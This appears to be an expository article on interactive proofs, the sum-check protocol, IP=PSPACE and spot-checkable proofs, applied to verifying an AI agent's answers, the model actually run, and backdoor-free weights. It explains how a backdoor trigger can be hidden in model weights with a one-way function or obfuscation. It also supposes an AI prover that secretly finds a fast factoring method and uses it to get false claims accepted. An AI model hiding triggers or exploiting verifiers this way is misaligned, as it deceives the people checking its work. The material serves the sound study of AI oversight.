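# Cheap verification of powerful provers: what interactive proofs can check and what cryptography can hide in AI systems

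## What it means for a weak verifier to check a strong prover

Interactive proofs are protocols that let a party with little computing power check the claims of a party with far more. Computer scientists introduced them in 1985 and learned over the next few years that the weaker party can check claims it could never have worked out alone. Cryptographers, however, have shown that checking also has limits. Under assumptions that most specialists accept, someone can write a program so that no reader could discover certain facts about it in a realistic amount of time. Both findings matter for artificial intelligence because people now rely on systems whose work they cannot redo and whose internals they cannot read.

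Suppose that a conference organiser gives an AI agent the constraints on 200 talks (who speaks, which rooms are free, which sessions must not overlap) and the agent replies that no timetable satisfies them all. The organiser may want assurance about three claims:

- the answer is correct, so that there really is no such timetable;
- a stated model produced the answer, and the company that runs the agent did not quietly put a cheaper model in its place;
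- the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that fix its behaviour, contain no hidden rule, such as one that favours a certain sponsor whenever a certain phrase appears in the request.

The organiser cannot settle any of these alone. There are too many possible timetables to try, the model may need hardware that the organiser does not own, and a person learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers.

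### Prover, verifier and two conditions

In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, an untrusted prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier with little computing power decides whether to accept the claim. The prover is the agent when the claim is that its answer is correct, and the company that runs the agent when the claim is about which model it used. For the claim that the weights are clean, the prover would be the developer who trained the model, if the developer offers any evidence at all. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses the same terms for neural networks. In its example, a powerful AI system writes code by methods that nobody can follow, and a weaker, trusted system that could not have written the code has to judge whether it meets the specification.

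Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) gave the original definition of interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They allowed the prover unlimited computing power, gave the verifier a modest amount of time, and let both toss coins and exchange messages. They compared older notions of proof to writing a proof in a book, and their own to explaining one in class, where a listener can interrupt at a doubtful step. Babai (1985) independently proposed a closely related definition in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. Babai and Moran (1988) explain it by casting the verifier as King Arthur, who recognises the intellect of the prover, the wizard Merlin, but does not trust him. Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, while the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues may keep them secret, but this difference turned out not to affect what a prover can prove.

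Such a protocol must satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, always or with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set bounds for both in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). For an input of n bits, the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/nᵏ for any prover strategy. Both bounds must hold for every fixed k once n is large enough. If the parties repeat the protocol many times and the verifier takes the majority result, the error falls below 2⁻ⁿ.

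Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier only has to trust its own coin tosses. It does not need to know the prover's program, so a sound protocol works even when the prover is an AI model that nobody understands.

The two conditions require nothing of the prover when the claim is false, so a rejection may mean only that the prover was incompetent. They also concern only the specification, the exact formal statement that the check establishes. If the organiser forgot to write down that one speaker has to leave by noon, a perfect proof about the listed constraints doesn't show whether that speaker can leave on time.

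### Five classes of problem

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The basic dividing line is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives conference scheduling as an everyday source of satisfiability problems (SAT), which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Versions of the scheduling problem can illustrate all five classes that matter here.

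| Class | What belongs to it | Conference example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Does this finished timetable contain a clash? |
| NP | Problems where every true "yes" has a certificate: a written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time without asking questions | Does a clash-free timetable exist? |
| coNP | The mirror image of NP: every true "no" has such a certificate | Is it true that no clash-free timetable exists? |
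| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two organisers with opposite aims take turns fixing sessions. Can the one who moves first always force a clash-free result? |
| NEXP | Problems where every true "yes" has a certificate, but one that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check | A few pages of rules describe a conference with 2ⁿ sessions. Does a clash-free timetable exist? |

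P lies inside both NP and coNP. PSPACE contains all three, because a computer can try one timetable after another while reusing the same memory, and NEXP contains PSPACE. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than NEXP, but most of the other differences between these classes are only conjectured, including the one between P and NP.

The claim that a solution exists has a short certificate, which is the solution itself. The agent hands over a timetable and the organiser checks it for clashes. The claim that no solution exists has no obvious certificate of this kind. With n yes-or-no decisions there are 2ⁿ candidate timetables, and a list of what is wrong with each would be far too long to read. Some cases have a short proof, such as when eleven speakers insist on the same hour and the building has ten rooms. But nobody has found a kind of short proof that works for every unsolvable set of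 constraints, or proved that none exists.

Interaction can let a verifier check a claim without a certificate, as in the original example from Goldwasser and colleagues. The claim is that a number y has no square root modulo x, meaning that there is no integer z for which z² and y leave the same remainder when divided by x. If x is large and its factors are unknown, the verifier has no efficient way to decide this alone. The protocol works as follows.

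1. The verifier picks a random z that shares no factor with x, and secretly tosses a coin.
2. On heads the verifier sends the remainder of z², on tails the remainder of y·z².
3. The prover has to say which way the coin fell.

Modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4. If y is 3, which is not a square, the tails messages are always 3, 5 or 6, and a prover who can recognise squares identifies the coin flip correctly every time. If y is 2, which is a square, the tails messages are 1, 2 or 4, with the same frequencies as the heads messages, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. Guessing would give twenty correct answers in a row less than once in a million attempts.

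This claim also has an ordinary certificate, the factorisation of x. But Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson built a similar protocol for a claim for which nobody knew a short certificate, that two networks remain different however their points are relabelled. Babai and Moran note that interaction makes it hard for third parties to accept the outcome, because the verifier has to toss the coins in person. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the verifier and the prover colluded.

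A few messages are probably not enough to verify every claim that no solution exists (the class coNP). Babai and Moran show that if a constant number of rounds were enough, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which most theorists do not expect. This limit applies only to short conversations. Babai, Fortnow and Lund remark that for years nobody recognised the power of the 1985 models. With a polynomial number of rounds, interactive proofs can verify all of PSPACE (the theorem IP=PSPACE), and with two provers who cannot talk to each other, they can verify all of NEXP.

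Of the three claims about the conference agent, "no timetable exists" belongs to coNP. "This model produced this answer" belongs to P if the model's weights and random choices are known, because a verifier can check it by rerunning a fixed calculation. The difficulty is the amount of computation, so a verifier gains something only if checking takes much less work than rerunning. The prover's work must also be feasible, since no company has unlimited computing power. Protocols that meet both requirements are called doubly efficient. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs much faster.

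The claim that the weights contain no hidden rule is the least familiar of the three. Engineers call such a rule a backdoor, and an input that sets it off a trigger. Defining misbehaviour in a form that a computer can test is hard, but given such a definition, a trigger is a short certificate that the backdoor exists. The claim that there is no trigger covers every possible input, so it has the same form as the claim that there is no timetable.

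### Proofs and arguments

The square-root protocol is sound against any prover, but many protocols in practical use offer a weaker guarantee. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed the word "argument" for a protocol in which the verifier's faith in the claim rests on an assumption, such as that the prover cannot solve a certain mathematical problem in time, that two provers cannot communicate, or that quantum physics is right. The term now has a narrower technical meaning, a protocol that is sound only against provers too weak to break a stated cryptographic assumption. As Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument system, and the verifier relies on their taking too much computing power to find.

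Verifiers accept this because arguments are more efficient. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which treats an AI model as the prover and a human as the verifier, gives protocols of both kinds and describes arguments as trading security for efficiency. It is also reasonable to assume that a prover has limits, since every real one does. Brassard and Crépeau objected very strongly to colleagues who called their protocols "pseudo-proofs".

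The distinction matters more when provers keep getting stronger. The error bound in an interactive proof doesn't depend on the prover's ability, so the organiser can switch to a stronger model and keep the protocol. In an argument, as Chen and colleagues note, a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it can compute. Designers can allow for faster hardware by using larger numbers, but they have no such remedy against a new algorithm. In one of Brassard and Crépeau's own protocols, a prover with a very fast factoring method could "prove" false statements, and they add that nobody had shown such a method to be impossible. An AI system that is good at mathematics might find one and would have no reason to disclose it.

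In the interactive arguments that Brassard and Crépeau discuss, a cheating prover has to break the cryptographic assumption while the protocol is running, so an attack that takes months on a supercomputer is of no use. This time limit gives less protection in non-interactive arguments, where the prover sends a single message and may spend months preparing it.

### What hiding rests on

Cryptographic assumptions also protect secrets, and the results about hiding facts inside programs use two notions in particular.

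A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. In Thaler's example, Alice picks a random password x and publishes h(x), where h is a one-way function. Anyone can test a guess by applying h to it, but finding an input that gives the published value would take enormous computing power. The usual candidate is multiplication of large primes. Computers multiply them quickly, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are numbers of about 400 decimal digits that nobody could expect to factor with all the equipment and algorithms available. A one-way function must be hard to reverse on typical inputs, not just a few. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. Because guesses are easy to test, finding x is an NP search problem, so if P equalled NP, a computer could easily reverse every such function. Assuming that one-way functions exist is therefore at least as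 strong as assuming that P and NP differ.

Two things are computationally indistinguishable if they look the same to anyone with limited time. Goldwasser and colleagues define this using an algorithm that receives a sample from one of two sources and outputs 0 or 1. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time algorithm, the probability of outputting 1 is almost the same for both, with a gap that shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every k. An algorithm with unlimited time might still separate them easily. For example, a generator that stretches a random 100-bit seed into 1,000 bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so an algorithm that could try every seed would almost never mistake a truly random string for the generator's output. If the generator is good, a polynomial-time algorithm can do barely better than guess. When researchers call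 a backdoor computationally undetectable, they mean that, given a stated assumption, no polynomial-time procedure can tell the tampered model from one without the backdoor.

How much an inspector can find also depends on access. An inspector with black-box access can only give a model inputs and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the weights. If a rule responds to one particular string of 128 bits, a million random black-box tests will find it with a probability of about 3 in 10³³. Someone reading the program's text might find the string there, unless the programmer has used a one-way function h to hide it. The program can store h(x) in place of the trigger x, apply h to each input and compare the results. The reader can then see that there is a rule but can't work out what triggers it. Program obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it computes the same function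 while its text reveals as little as possible, can also hide the existence of the rule.

In these results, nobody gives the inspector evidence that the program is clean, and the program's author may have worked to hide that it isn't. In an interactive proof, the verifier has help from a prover who wants to convince it and does the hard work of finding the evidence. The two bodies of theory therefore don't contradict each other, but neither is enough by itself to determine what an organiser can learn about an AI agent. That depends on whether, for each of the answer, the model behind it and the weights, someone can supply a proof and has a reason to.

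## Counting solutions with an untrusted prover: the sum-check protocol and IP=PSPACE

The claim that no timetable exists is a claim about a count, namely that exactly zero of the candidate timetables satisfy the constraints. In December 1989 four computer scientists found a way for a weak verifier to check such claims for any count, including zero. The prover claims that a logical formula has exactly K satisfying assignments, which are ways to set its variables to true or false that make the whole formula true. The verifier checks this by exchanging one short message with the prover for each variable, without going through the assignments.

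This method, the sum-check protocol, surprised the field. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) that theorists had generally expected interactive proofs to reach little further than NP, and had not expected them to cover all of coNP. Babai describes in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) how quickly that view changed. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan emailed a few friends a result that needed several provers. On 13 December, he, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff announced a protocol that needed only one. On 26 December, Adi Shamir announced that the method extends to all of PSPACE.

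### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The two parties first translate the formula into arithmetic, a step that theorists call arithmetisation. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, and make three replacements:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x;
- "x and y" becomes xy;
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy.

If every variable is 0 or 1, the resulting polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Summing it over all 2ⁿ assignments therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments.

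The polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. When x₁ is 7 and x₂ is 20, the formula "x₁ or x₂" has no meaning, but x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 7 + 20 − 140 = −113. To keep the numbers short, the parties calculate in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which they can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The simplest finite fields consist of the remainders modulo a prime number p. Modulo 101, for instance, −113 becomes 89.

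The prime has to be larger than the largest possible count, since otherwise K and K + p would look the same. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, uses a prime between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹. The modulus must be prime because the protocol relies on working in a field, where a nonzero polynomial of degree d (the highest power in it) has at most d roots. This fails modulo 8, where X² − 1 has the four roots 1, 3, 5 and 7. In a field, two different polynomials of degree at most d can therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree.

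The verifier evaluates the polynomial by following the formula, one "and", "or" or "not" at a time, which takes a number of steps proportional to the formula's length. It doesn't multiply the polynomial out, because that could produce exponentially many terms. The polynomial's degree in each variable is at most the number of times that variable occurs in the formula.

### The protocol round by round

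A simpler protocol would split the count one variable at a time. The verifier asks how many of the K assignments have x₁ false and how many have x₁ true, checks that the two numbers add up to K, picks one of the two cases at random and continues with x₂. If K is wrong, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. But the prover can arrange for only one to be wrong, which gives it an even chance of escaping detection in each round. In the worst case, the verifier catches the lie with probability only 1 in 2ⁿ.

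The sum-check protocol avoids this by setting x₁ to a random element of the field instead of 0 or 1. A lie about just one half then changes the claimed value at almost every point the verifier could pick. The protocol works as follows, where g is the polynomial.

1. The prover states K.
2. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It is supposed to be the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂ to xₙ.
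3. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is not too high and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = K.
4. The verifier picks a random field element r₁ and sends it. The prover now has to defend a new claim, that the sum over the remaining variables is g₁(r₁) when x₁ = r₁.
5. The parties treat x₂, x₃ and the rest in the same way.
6. When every variable has a value, there is nothing left to sum. The verifier works out g(r₁, …, rₙ) alone and compares it with the last claimed value.

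The formula "x₁ or x₂" is small enough to work through by hand. Three of its four assignments satisfy it. The table shows an honest prover who claims 3 and a cheating prover who claims 4. All calculations are modulo 101, and the random challenges are 7 and 20.

| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed count | 3 | 4 |
| First message | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
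| Claim after challenge 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Second message | 7 − 6X | X + 7 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| Claim after challenge 20 | 89 | 27 |
| Verifier's own value of g(7, 20) | 89, so accept | 89, so reject |

For the first message, an honest prover replaces x₁ with X and adds the polynomial's values at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. These are X and X + 1 − X = 1, so the message is X + 1.

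A cheat who claims 4 cannot send X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The message 2X + 1 passes that check, with the right count for the half where x₁ is false (one assignment) and the wrong count for the other half (three instead of two). But 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree only at X = 0, so just one of the 101 possible challenges would leave the cheat with a true claim to prove. When the challenge is 7, the true value is 8 and the claimed value is 15.

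The cheat must now support the false claim in round two. The honest second message, 7 − 6X, has values that add up to 8, so the cheat has to send a different polynomial, such as X + 7. This again agrees with the honest message only at X = 0. After the challenge 20, the cheat has claimed 27 and has no messages left to send. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at 7 and 20, gets 89 rather than 27, and rejects.

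The prover must send each polynomial before it sees the challenge, and the challenges must be unpredictable. If the cheat had known in advance that the first challenge would be 7, it could have sent 32X + 87. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 7 is 8, which is correct. The cheat could then have answered honestly in the remaining rounds, and the verifier would have accepted a false count.

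### How often a lie gets through

*Lecture Notes 22* distinguishes two cases when a round starts with a false claim. If the prover sends the correct polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 do not add up to the claimed sum, and the verifier rejects at once. If the prover sends a different polynomial of degree at most d, it agrees with the correct one at no more than d points. The verifier picks one of these points with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. If it picks any other point, the next round also starts with a false claim.

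A lie can succeed only if a false claim turns into a true one in some round. There are n rounds, so the probability that this happens is at most nd/|F|. In the example, n = 2, d = 1 and |F| = 101, so the bound is 2/101, or just under 2 percent. The best cheating strategy nearly reaches this bound. It has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding in the first round and, if that fails, the same chance in the second, for a total of 201/10,201.

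Larger fields make the error negligible. For a formula with 50 variables, each occurring at most 20 times, and a prime just above 2⁵⁰, the verifier accepts a false claim less than once in a trillion attempts. Its work is still small, since it receives 50 short polynomials, checks one addition for each, and evaluates the formula's polynomial once. Until that last step, all it needs to know about the formula is a limit on the degree.

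### The original protocol and the polynomial hierarchy

Lund and colleagues counted something slightly different, and they credit the version for formulas to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir. Suppose N speakers each need their own slot out of N time slots, and a table has a 1 wherever a speaker can take a slot and a 0 elsewhere. The number of ways to give every speaker a slot they can take is the permanent of the table, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute, but nobody knows a fast way to compute permanents.

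In this protocol the prover states the permanent of the N × N table and then the permanents of the N smaller tables left when the first speaker takes each slot in turn. The verifier uses the formula connecting these values to check that they are consistent. If the first value is false but the check passes, at least one of the others must also be false, but the verifier doesn't know which.

The main new idea was a way to merge two doubtful claims into one. The verifier draws a straight line through two tables C and D, so that C + x(D − C) gives C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. Along this line, the permanent is a polynomial in x of degree at most the number of rows in the tables. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks it against the two earlier claims. The verifier then picks a random x, which gives one new table and one claimed permanent. If either of the old claims was false,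 the new one is almost certainly false. Repeated merging leaves one smaller table, and the process continues until the table has a single entry, which the verifier can read. With a prime p between N! and twice N!, the verifier accepts a false claim about an N × N table with probability below N³/p. For ten speakers, this is less than 1 in 3,600.

Earlier theorems by Leslie Valiant and Seinosuke Toda together imply that anyone who can compute permanents can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes coNP. This protocol therefore gives interactive proofs for all these problems. Beame and Lowd (2004), in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, call this surprising because any constant number of exchanges is enough for no more problems than two exchanges are, while an unlimited number is enough for the entire hierarchy.

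### From counting to games

PSPACE contains problems that look harder than counting, such as deciding who can win the game in which two organisers with opposite aims take turns fixing sessions. The first organiser can force a clash-free result if there is an opening choice such that, for every reply, there is a second choice, and so on until all the sessions are fixed without a clash. Logicians write such statements as quantified formulas, in which ∃x means "for some value of x" and ∀x means "for both values of x". A computer can quickly translate any problem in PSPACE into the question of whether a particular quantified formula is true, so an interactive proof for that question covers the whole class.

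The translation into arithmetic also replaces ∃x with the sum of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and ∀x with their product. The final number is zero if the formula is false and positive if it is true.

For example, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are the same. The statement "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from it" is true. Summing over x₂ gives x₁ + (1 − x₁) = 1, and the product over x₁ is 1 × 1 = 1. The statement "there is an x₂ that differs from every x₁" is false. Taking the product over x₁ first gives x₂(1 − x₂), which is 0 at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the sum over x₂ is 0.

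The verifier can run the protocol as before and, for each ∀, check a product instead of a sum. But the multiplication in the second statement raised the polynomial's degree in x₂ from one to two, and each further ∀ doubles the degree again. After thirty of them, a single message could have more than a billion coefficients, too many for a verifier with limited time to read.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, removed this obstacle, and Babai's account explains how. Directly after each ∀, Shamir adds a new copy of every earlier variable and requires the copy to equal the original. From then on the formula uses only the copies, so no variable stays in use long enough for its degree to double many times. *Worksheet 3* (2023), from a summer school on probabilistic proofs, calls a formula "simple" if at most one ∀ stands between a variable's introduction and any of its occurrences. The formula ∀x₁∀x₂∃x₃((x₁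 or x₂) and x₃) is simple. The formula ∃x₁∀x₂((x₁ or x₂) and ∀x₃(x₁ or x₃)) is not, because the last x₁ comes after both ∀x₂ and ∀x₃.

According to Babai, the rewriting at most squares the length of the formula, and the degree then stays proportional to the original length. The final number can still be as large as about 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. The prover therefore begins by naming a prime below 2ⁿ that does not divide this number and giving a short proof that it is prime. Both parties then calculate modulo that prime.

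Alexander Shen later found another way to keep the degree low. Raising 0 or 1 to a higher power doesn't change it, so the parties can replace a polynomial f(x) by x·f(1) + (1 − x)·f(0), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree at most one. In the example above, x₂(1 − x₂) would become 0. Each replacement takes an extra round. The prover sends f, and the verifier checks that the replacement gives the number claimed in the previous round, then picks a new random value for x. In the version in *Lecture Notes 22*, a formula with 50 quantifiers takes 1,325 rounds, but the number of rounds still grows polynomially with the number of quantifiers.

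### Why one prover reaches no further

No protocol with a single prover can handle problems outside PSPACE. The proof uses a tree of all the conversations the prover and verifier could have about a given claim, with a branch for each possible message. *Lecture Notes 22* describes how a computer can calculate the best prover's chance of success from this tree. The computer records whether the verifier accepts at the end of each conversation. Where the prover sends the next message, the computer takes the highest value among the branches, because the best prover would choose that one. Where the verifier sends the next message, the computer takes the average, weighted by the probability of each message.

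The number at the root is the highest probability with which any prover could get the claim accepted. By completeness and soundness, this is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false, so the computer can tell which from the number. The tree has exponentially many branches, but the computer can follow them one at a time and reuse its memory. This may take exponential time but needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem belongs to PSPACE.

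Together, the two directions prove that IP=PSPACE. In Shamir's formulation, a verifier with randomness and interaction can check in polynomial time exactly the proofs that a prover can generate with polynomial space. A single prover therefore cannot convince a verifier of every true claim in NEXP unless NEXP=PSPACE.

The theorem also limits how powerful a prover needs to be. Babai notes, crediting Paul Feldman, that a prover with polynomial memory is always enough, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

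### What a real model could prove

The main obstacle to using this theorem for AI systems is the time an honest prover needs. For a formula with 50 variables, the sum-check prover has to evaluate the polynomial about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) times, or a small multiple of that if variables occur more than once. At a billion evaluations per second, 2⁵⁰ evaluations take 13 days, and a formula with 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years. If the conference organiser has 32 combinations of room and time, each of the 200 talks needs five yes-or-no variables, which makes 1,000 variables and about 10³⁰¹ possible assignments.

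A theorem about unlimited provers therefore does not show that any real model can produce the proof. *Lecture 5*, a set of slides from Georgetown University, concludes that IP=PSPACE is not a practical result, mainly because the honest prover would need more than polynomial time even for very simple problems. This seems unavoidable for counting, since nobody knows a general method that takes much less than 2ⁿ steps.

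Some formulas are easier. If 50 variables fall into five groups of ten and no constraint connects different groups, the sum over all assignments is the product of five smaller sums. The prover then needs about 5,000 evaluations instead of 10¹⁵. So a model that found hidden structure in a formula might need far fewer evaluations than the 2ⁿ required by the general method. But the theorem gives no reason to expect such structure in the constraints of a real conference.

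Another difficulty is that proving an answer with sum-check can require counting solutions even when the model already has good reason to believe the answer. The formula "x₁ and not x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" has no satisfying assignment, because x₁ can't be both true and false. Yet the honest first message in the sum-check protocol is 3X(1 − X), where 3 is the number of ways to satisfy "x₂ or x₃". This polynomial is zero at X = 0 and X = 1, but not at a random challenge such as 7. To respond correctly to that challenge, the prover has to count the solutions of the rest of the formula, although they don't affect the final count. In this small case the prover could instead point to the contradiction, which is an ordinary certificate. If a large formula's contradiction has no short description, a prover that uses sum-check has to count even when it already knows that the total is zero.

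No one knows whether a different protocol could spare the prover this work. *Lecture 5* notes that every known interactive proof for the hardest problems in coNP requires a prover who can count solutions exactly. A prover who could only answer questions in NP could probably estimate the count closely, but the protocol needs the exact number. If someone found a protocol for weaker provers, an AI system that is good at solving constraints but not at counting could prove that a timetable is impossible.

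Defenders of the theorem's relevance can reply that this drawback affects only completeness. Soundness, as Thaler notes in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The bound nd/|F| comes from counting the roots of polynomials, so it doesn't depend on the prover's intelligence. In the worked example, the best cheating strategy has 201 chances in 10,201 of succeeding, whether a superhuman prover or a schoolchild uses it.

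This reply is correct, and it makes the protocol unusual among ways of supervising AI. When a person checks a model's work by reading it, a more capable model may also be better at hiding mistakes, whereas in the sum-check protocol extra ability can only help a model prove true claims. This guarantee assumes that the model cannot predict the verifier's random numbers. A model that predicted the challenge 7 could send 32X + 87 and have its false claim accepted, so predictable random numbers would give a more capable dishonest model an advantage.

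The reply also doesn't give the organiser a proof. If the model cannot do the honest prover's calculation, the verifier will reject a true claim or never receive the first message. The organiser is protected from a false "no timetable exists" but still has no answer. Soundness against unlimited provers is therefore useful only for claims that an actual model can prove.

Counting is one such case, in which the prover needs no ability beyond the one being tested. Suppose someone supplies a program, or a trained model, and claims that it computes permanents. In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the verifier asks only about permanents, so the program can act as the prover for its own result. Without reading the program, the verifier can conclude with high confidence either that the result is right or that the program gets some permanent wrong. This check requires the program to answer many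 more questions of the same type.

Babai describes how a user can correct the errors of a program that is right on most tables but not all. To find the permanent of an n × n table A, the user picks a random table B and runs the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each looks like a random table, so the program is probably right about all of them. The correct answers lie on a polynomial of degree at most n, and its value at zero is the permanent of A. The user repeats this with new random tables and takes the majority answer.

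The same self-checking works for the hardest problems in PSPACE. In 1990, Babai listed as an open question whether it also works for the hardest problems in NP, such as deciding whether a timetable exists. A program that only answers yes or no can easily support a "yes" by fixing one variable at a time until it has a complete timetable. It has no obvious way to support a "no", because the sum-check verifier needs counts of solutions.

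Most tasks people give AI agents are easier than counting all the solutions of a formula. For AI models, Chen and colleagues look for doubly efficient proofs, which keep the honest prover's work feasible. Such proofs can still use sum-check if the designers start from the calculation the prover carried out, without first translating it into a count over 2ⁿ assignments. That calculation must also be written down in full, because the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at the end, and a step such as "ask a human expert" has no known polynomial.

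## Proving that a stated model was run: spot-checked proofs and delegated computation

The conference organiser's second claim, that a stated model produced the answer, is about a fixed calculation. The organiser needs a doubly efficient proof of this claim, one that takes less work to check than rerunning the model and is practical for the company to produce.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

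Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random column of n numbers, r, multiplies it by B and then by A, and separately multiplies r by C. It accepts the claim if the two results are the same.

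Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n². For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this is about 5×10⁷ multiplications. Computing the product the standard way takes n³, or about 7×10¹⁰.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a cheat replaces 50 with 51. Modulo 101, with r = (7, 20), the verifier gets (68, 89) from A and B but (68, 8) from the false product, so it rejects. The error changes the second result by 20, the second entry of r, so the cheat escapes only when that entry is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. In a larger matrix, too, whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of the entry that multiplies a wrong number can hide the error. With a prime near 2³¹, a false product passes about once in two billion attempts.

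A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step multiplies the weights by a single column, which takes no longer than checking the result would, so checking each step separately saves no work. Once the reply is complete, the verifier can treat all its tokens as the columns of one matrix and check them together, which saves more work the longer the reply is.

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to hold the weights and receive the result of every multiplication. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves inference, the running of a trained model. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover has to account for about 6×10¹¹ numbers, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each.

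### Proofs that a verifier can check in a few places

A verifier could read less by checking a few of these numbers at random, but would probably miss a small error. For example, if a timetable for 200 talks contains a single clash, checking one random pair of talks has a 1 in 19,900 chance of finding it.

The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, states that a prover can rewrite any certificate so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, and the theorem is usually written NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)). For a claim of length n, the verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. It always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at least 1/2. The proof needs only polynomial length because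 the coin tosses have only polynomially many outcomes, which limits how many positions the verifier could read.

The simplest rewriting uses parities. The prover takes the bits of the certificate and writes down, for every possible group of them, whether the group contains an odd number of ones. For the bits 1, 0, 1, this gives a table of eight entries. Changing the middle bit changes four of them, because that bit belongs to half of the groups. In a certificate of any length, one wrong bit changes half of the table.

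Suppose the certificate must satisfy 1,000 equations modulo 2, such as "the first and third bits add up to 0", and violates just one. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads. If the violated equation is among them, which happens half the time, the summed equation is violated too. The summed equation is a statement about the parity of one group of bits, so the verifier can test it by reading one entry of the table.

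A full proof needs a few more checks. Real constraints also involve products of two bits, so the prover adds a second table with the parities of groups of products. A cheating prover might also supply tables that do not list the parities of anything, so the verifier picks two random groups and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the group of bits that belong to exactly one of the two. A table that nearly always passes this check agrees with a genuine parity table almost everywhere. Each of these checks reads only a few bits.

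The parity table for n bits has 2ⁿ entries, which is far too long. In the original proof of the theorem, the prover therefore first encodes the certificate as a polynomial of low degree. This encoding has only polynomial length, and errors still spread as they do in the parity table because, as in sum-check, two different polynomials agree at very few points. The verifier reads a few values of the polynomial and checks whether they are consistent. This check is a much smaller problem, so the parity tables for it are short enough for the prover to supply.

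A single check may miss a false proof half the time, but forty independent checks all miss it less than once in a trillion attempts. The verifier then reads forty times as many bits, but this number still doesn't depend on the length of the proof.

### Keeping the prover to one proof

These checks are sound only if the prover cannot change the proof after learning where the verifier will look. If the proof stays on the company's server and the verifier asks for individual bits, the server can make up each answer to suit the question. Theorists have found two remedies: a second prover and a cryptographic commitment.

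With two provers in separate rooms, the verifier asks the first all its questions, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the second. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answers are in effect a table fixed in advance. If the first prover departs from that table because of the other questions it has heard, the verifier may pick a question on which the two differ, and it can repeat the test until the chance of missing the difference is small.

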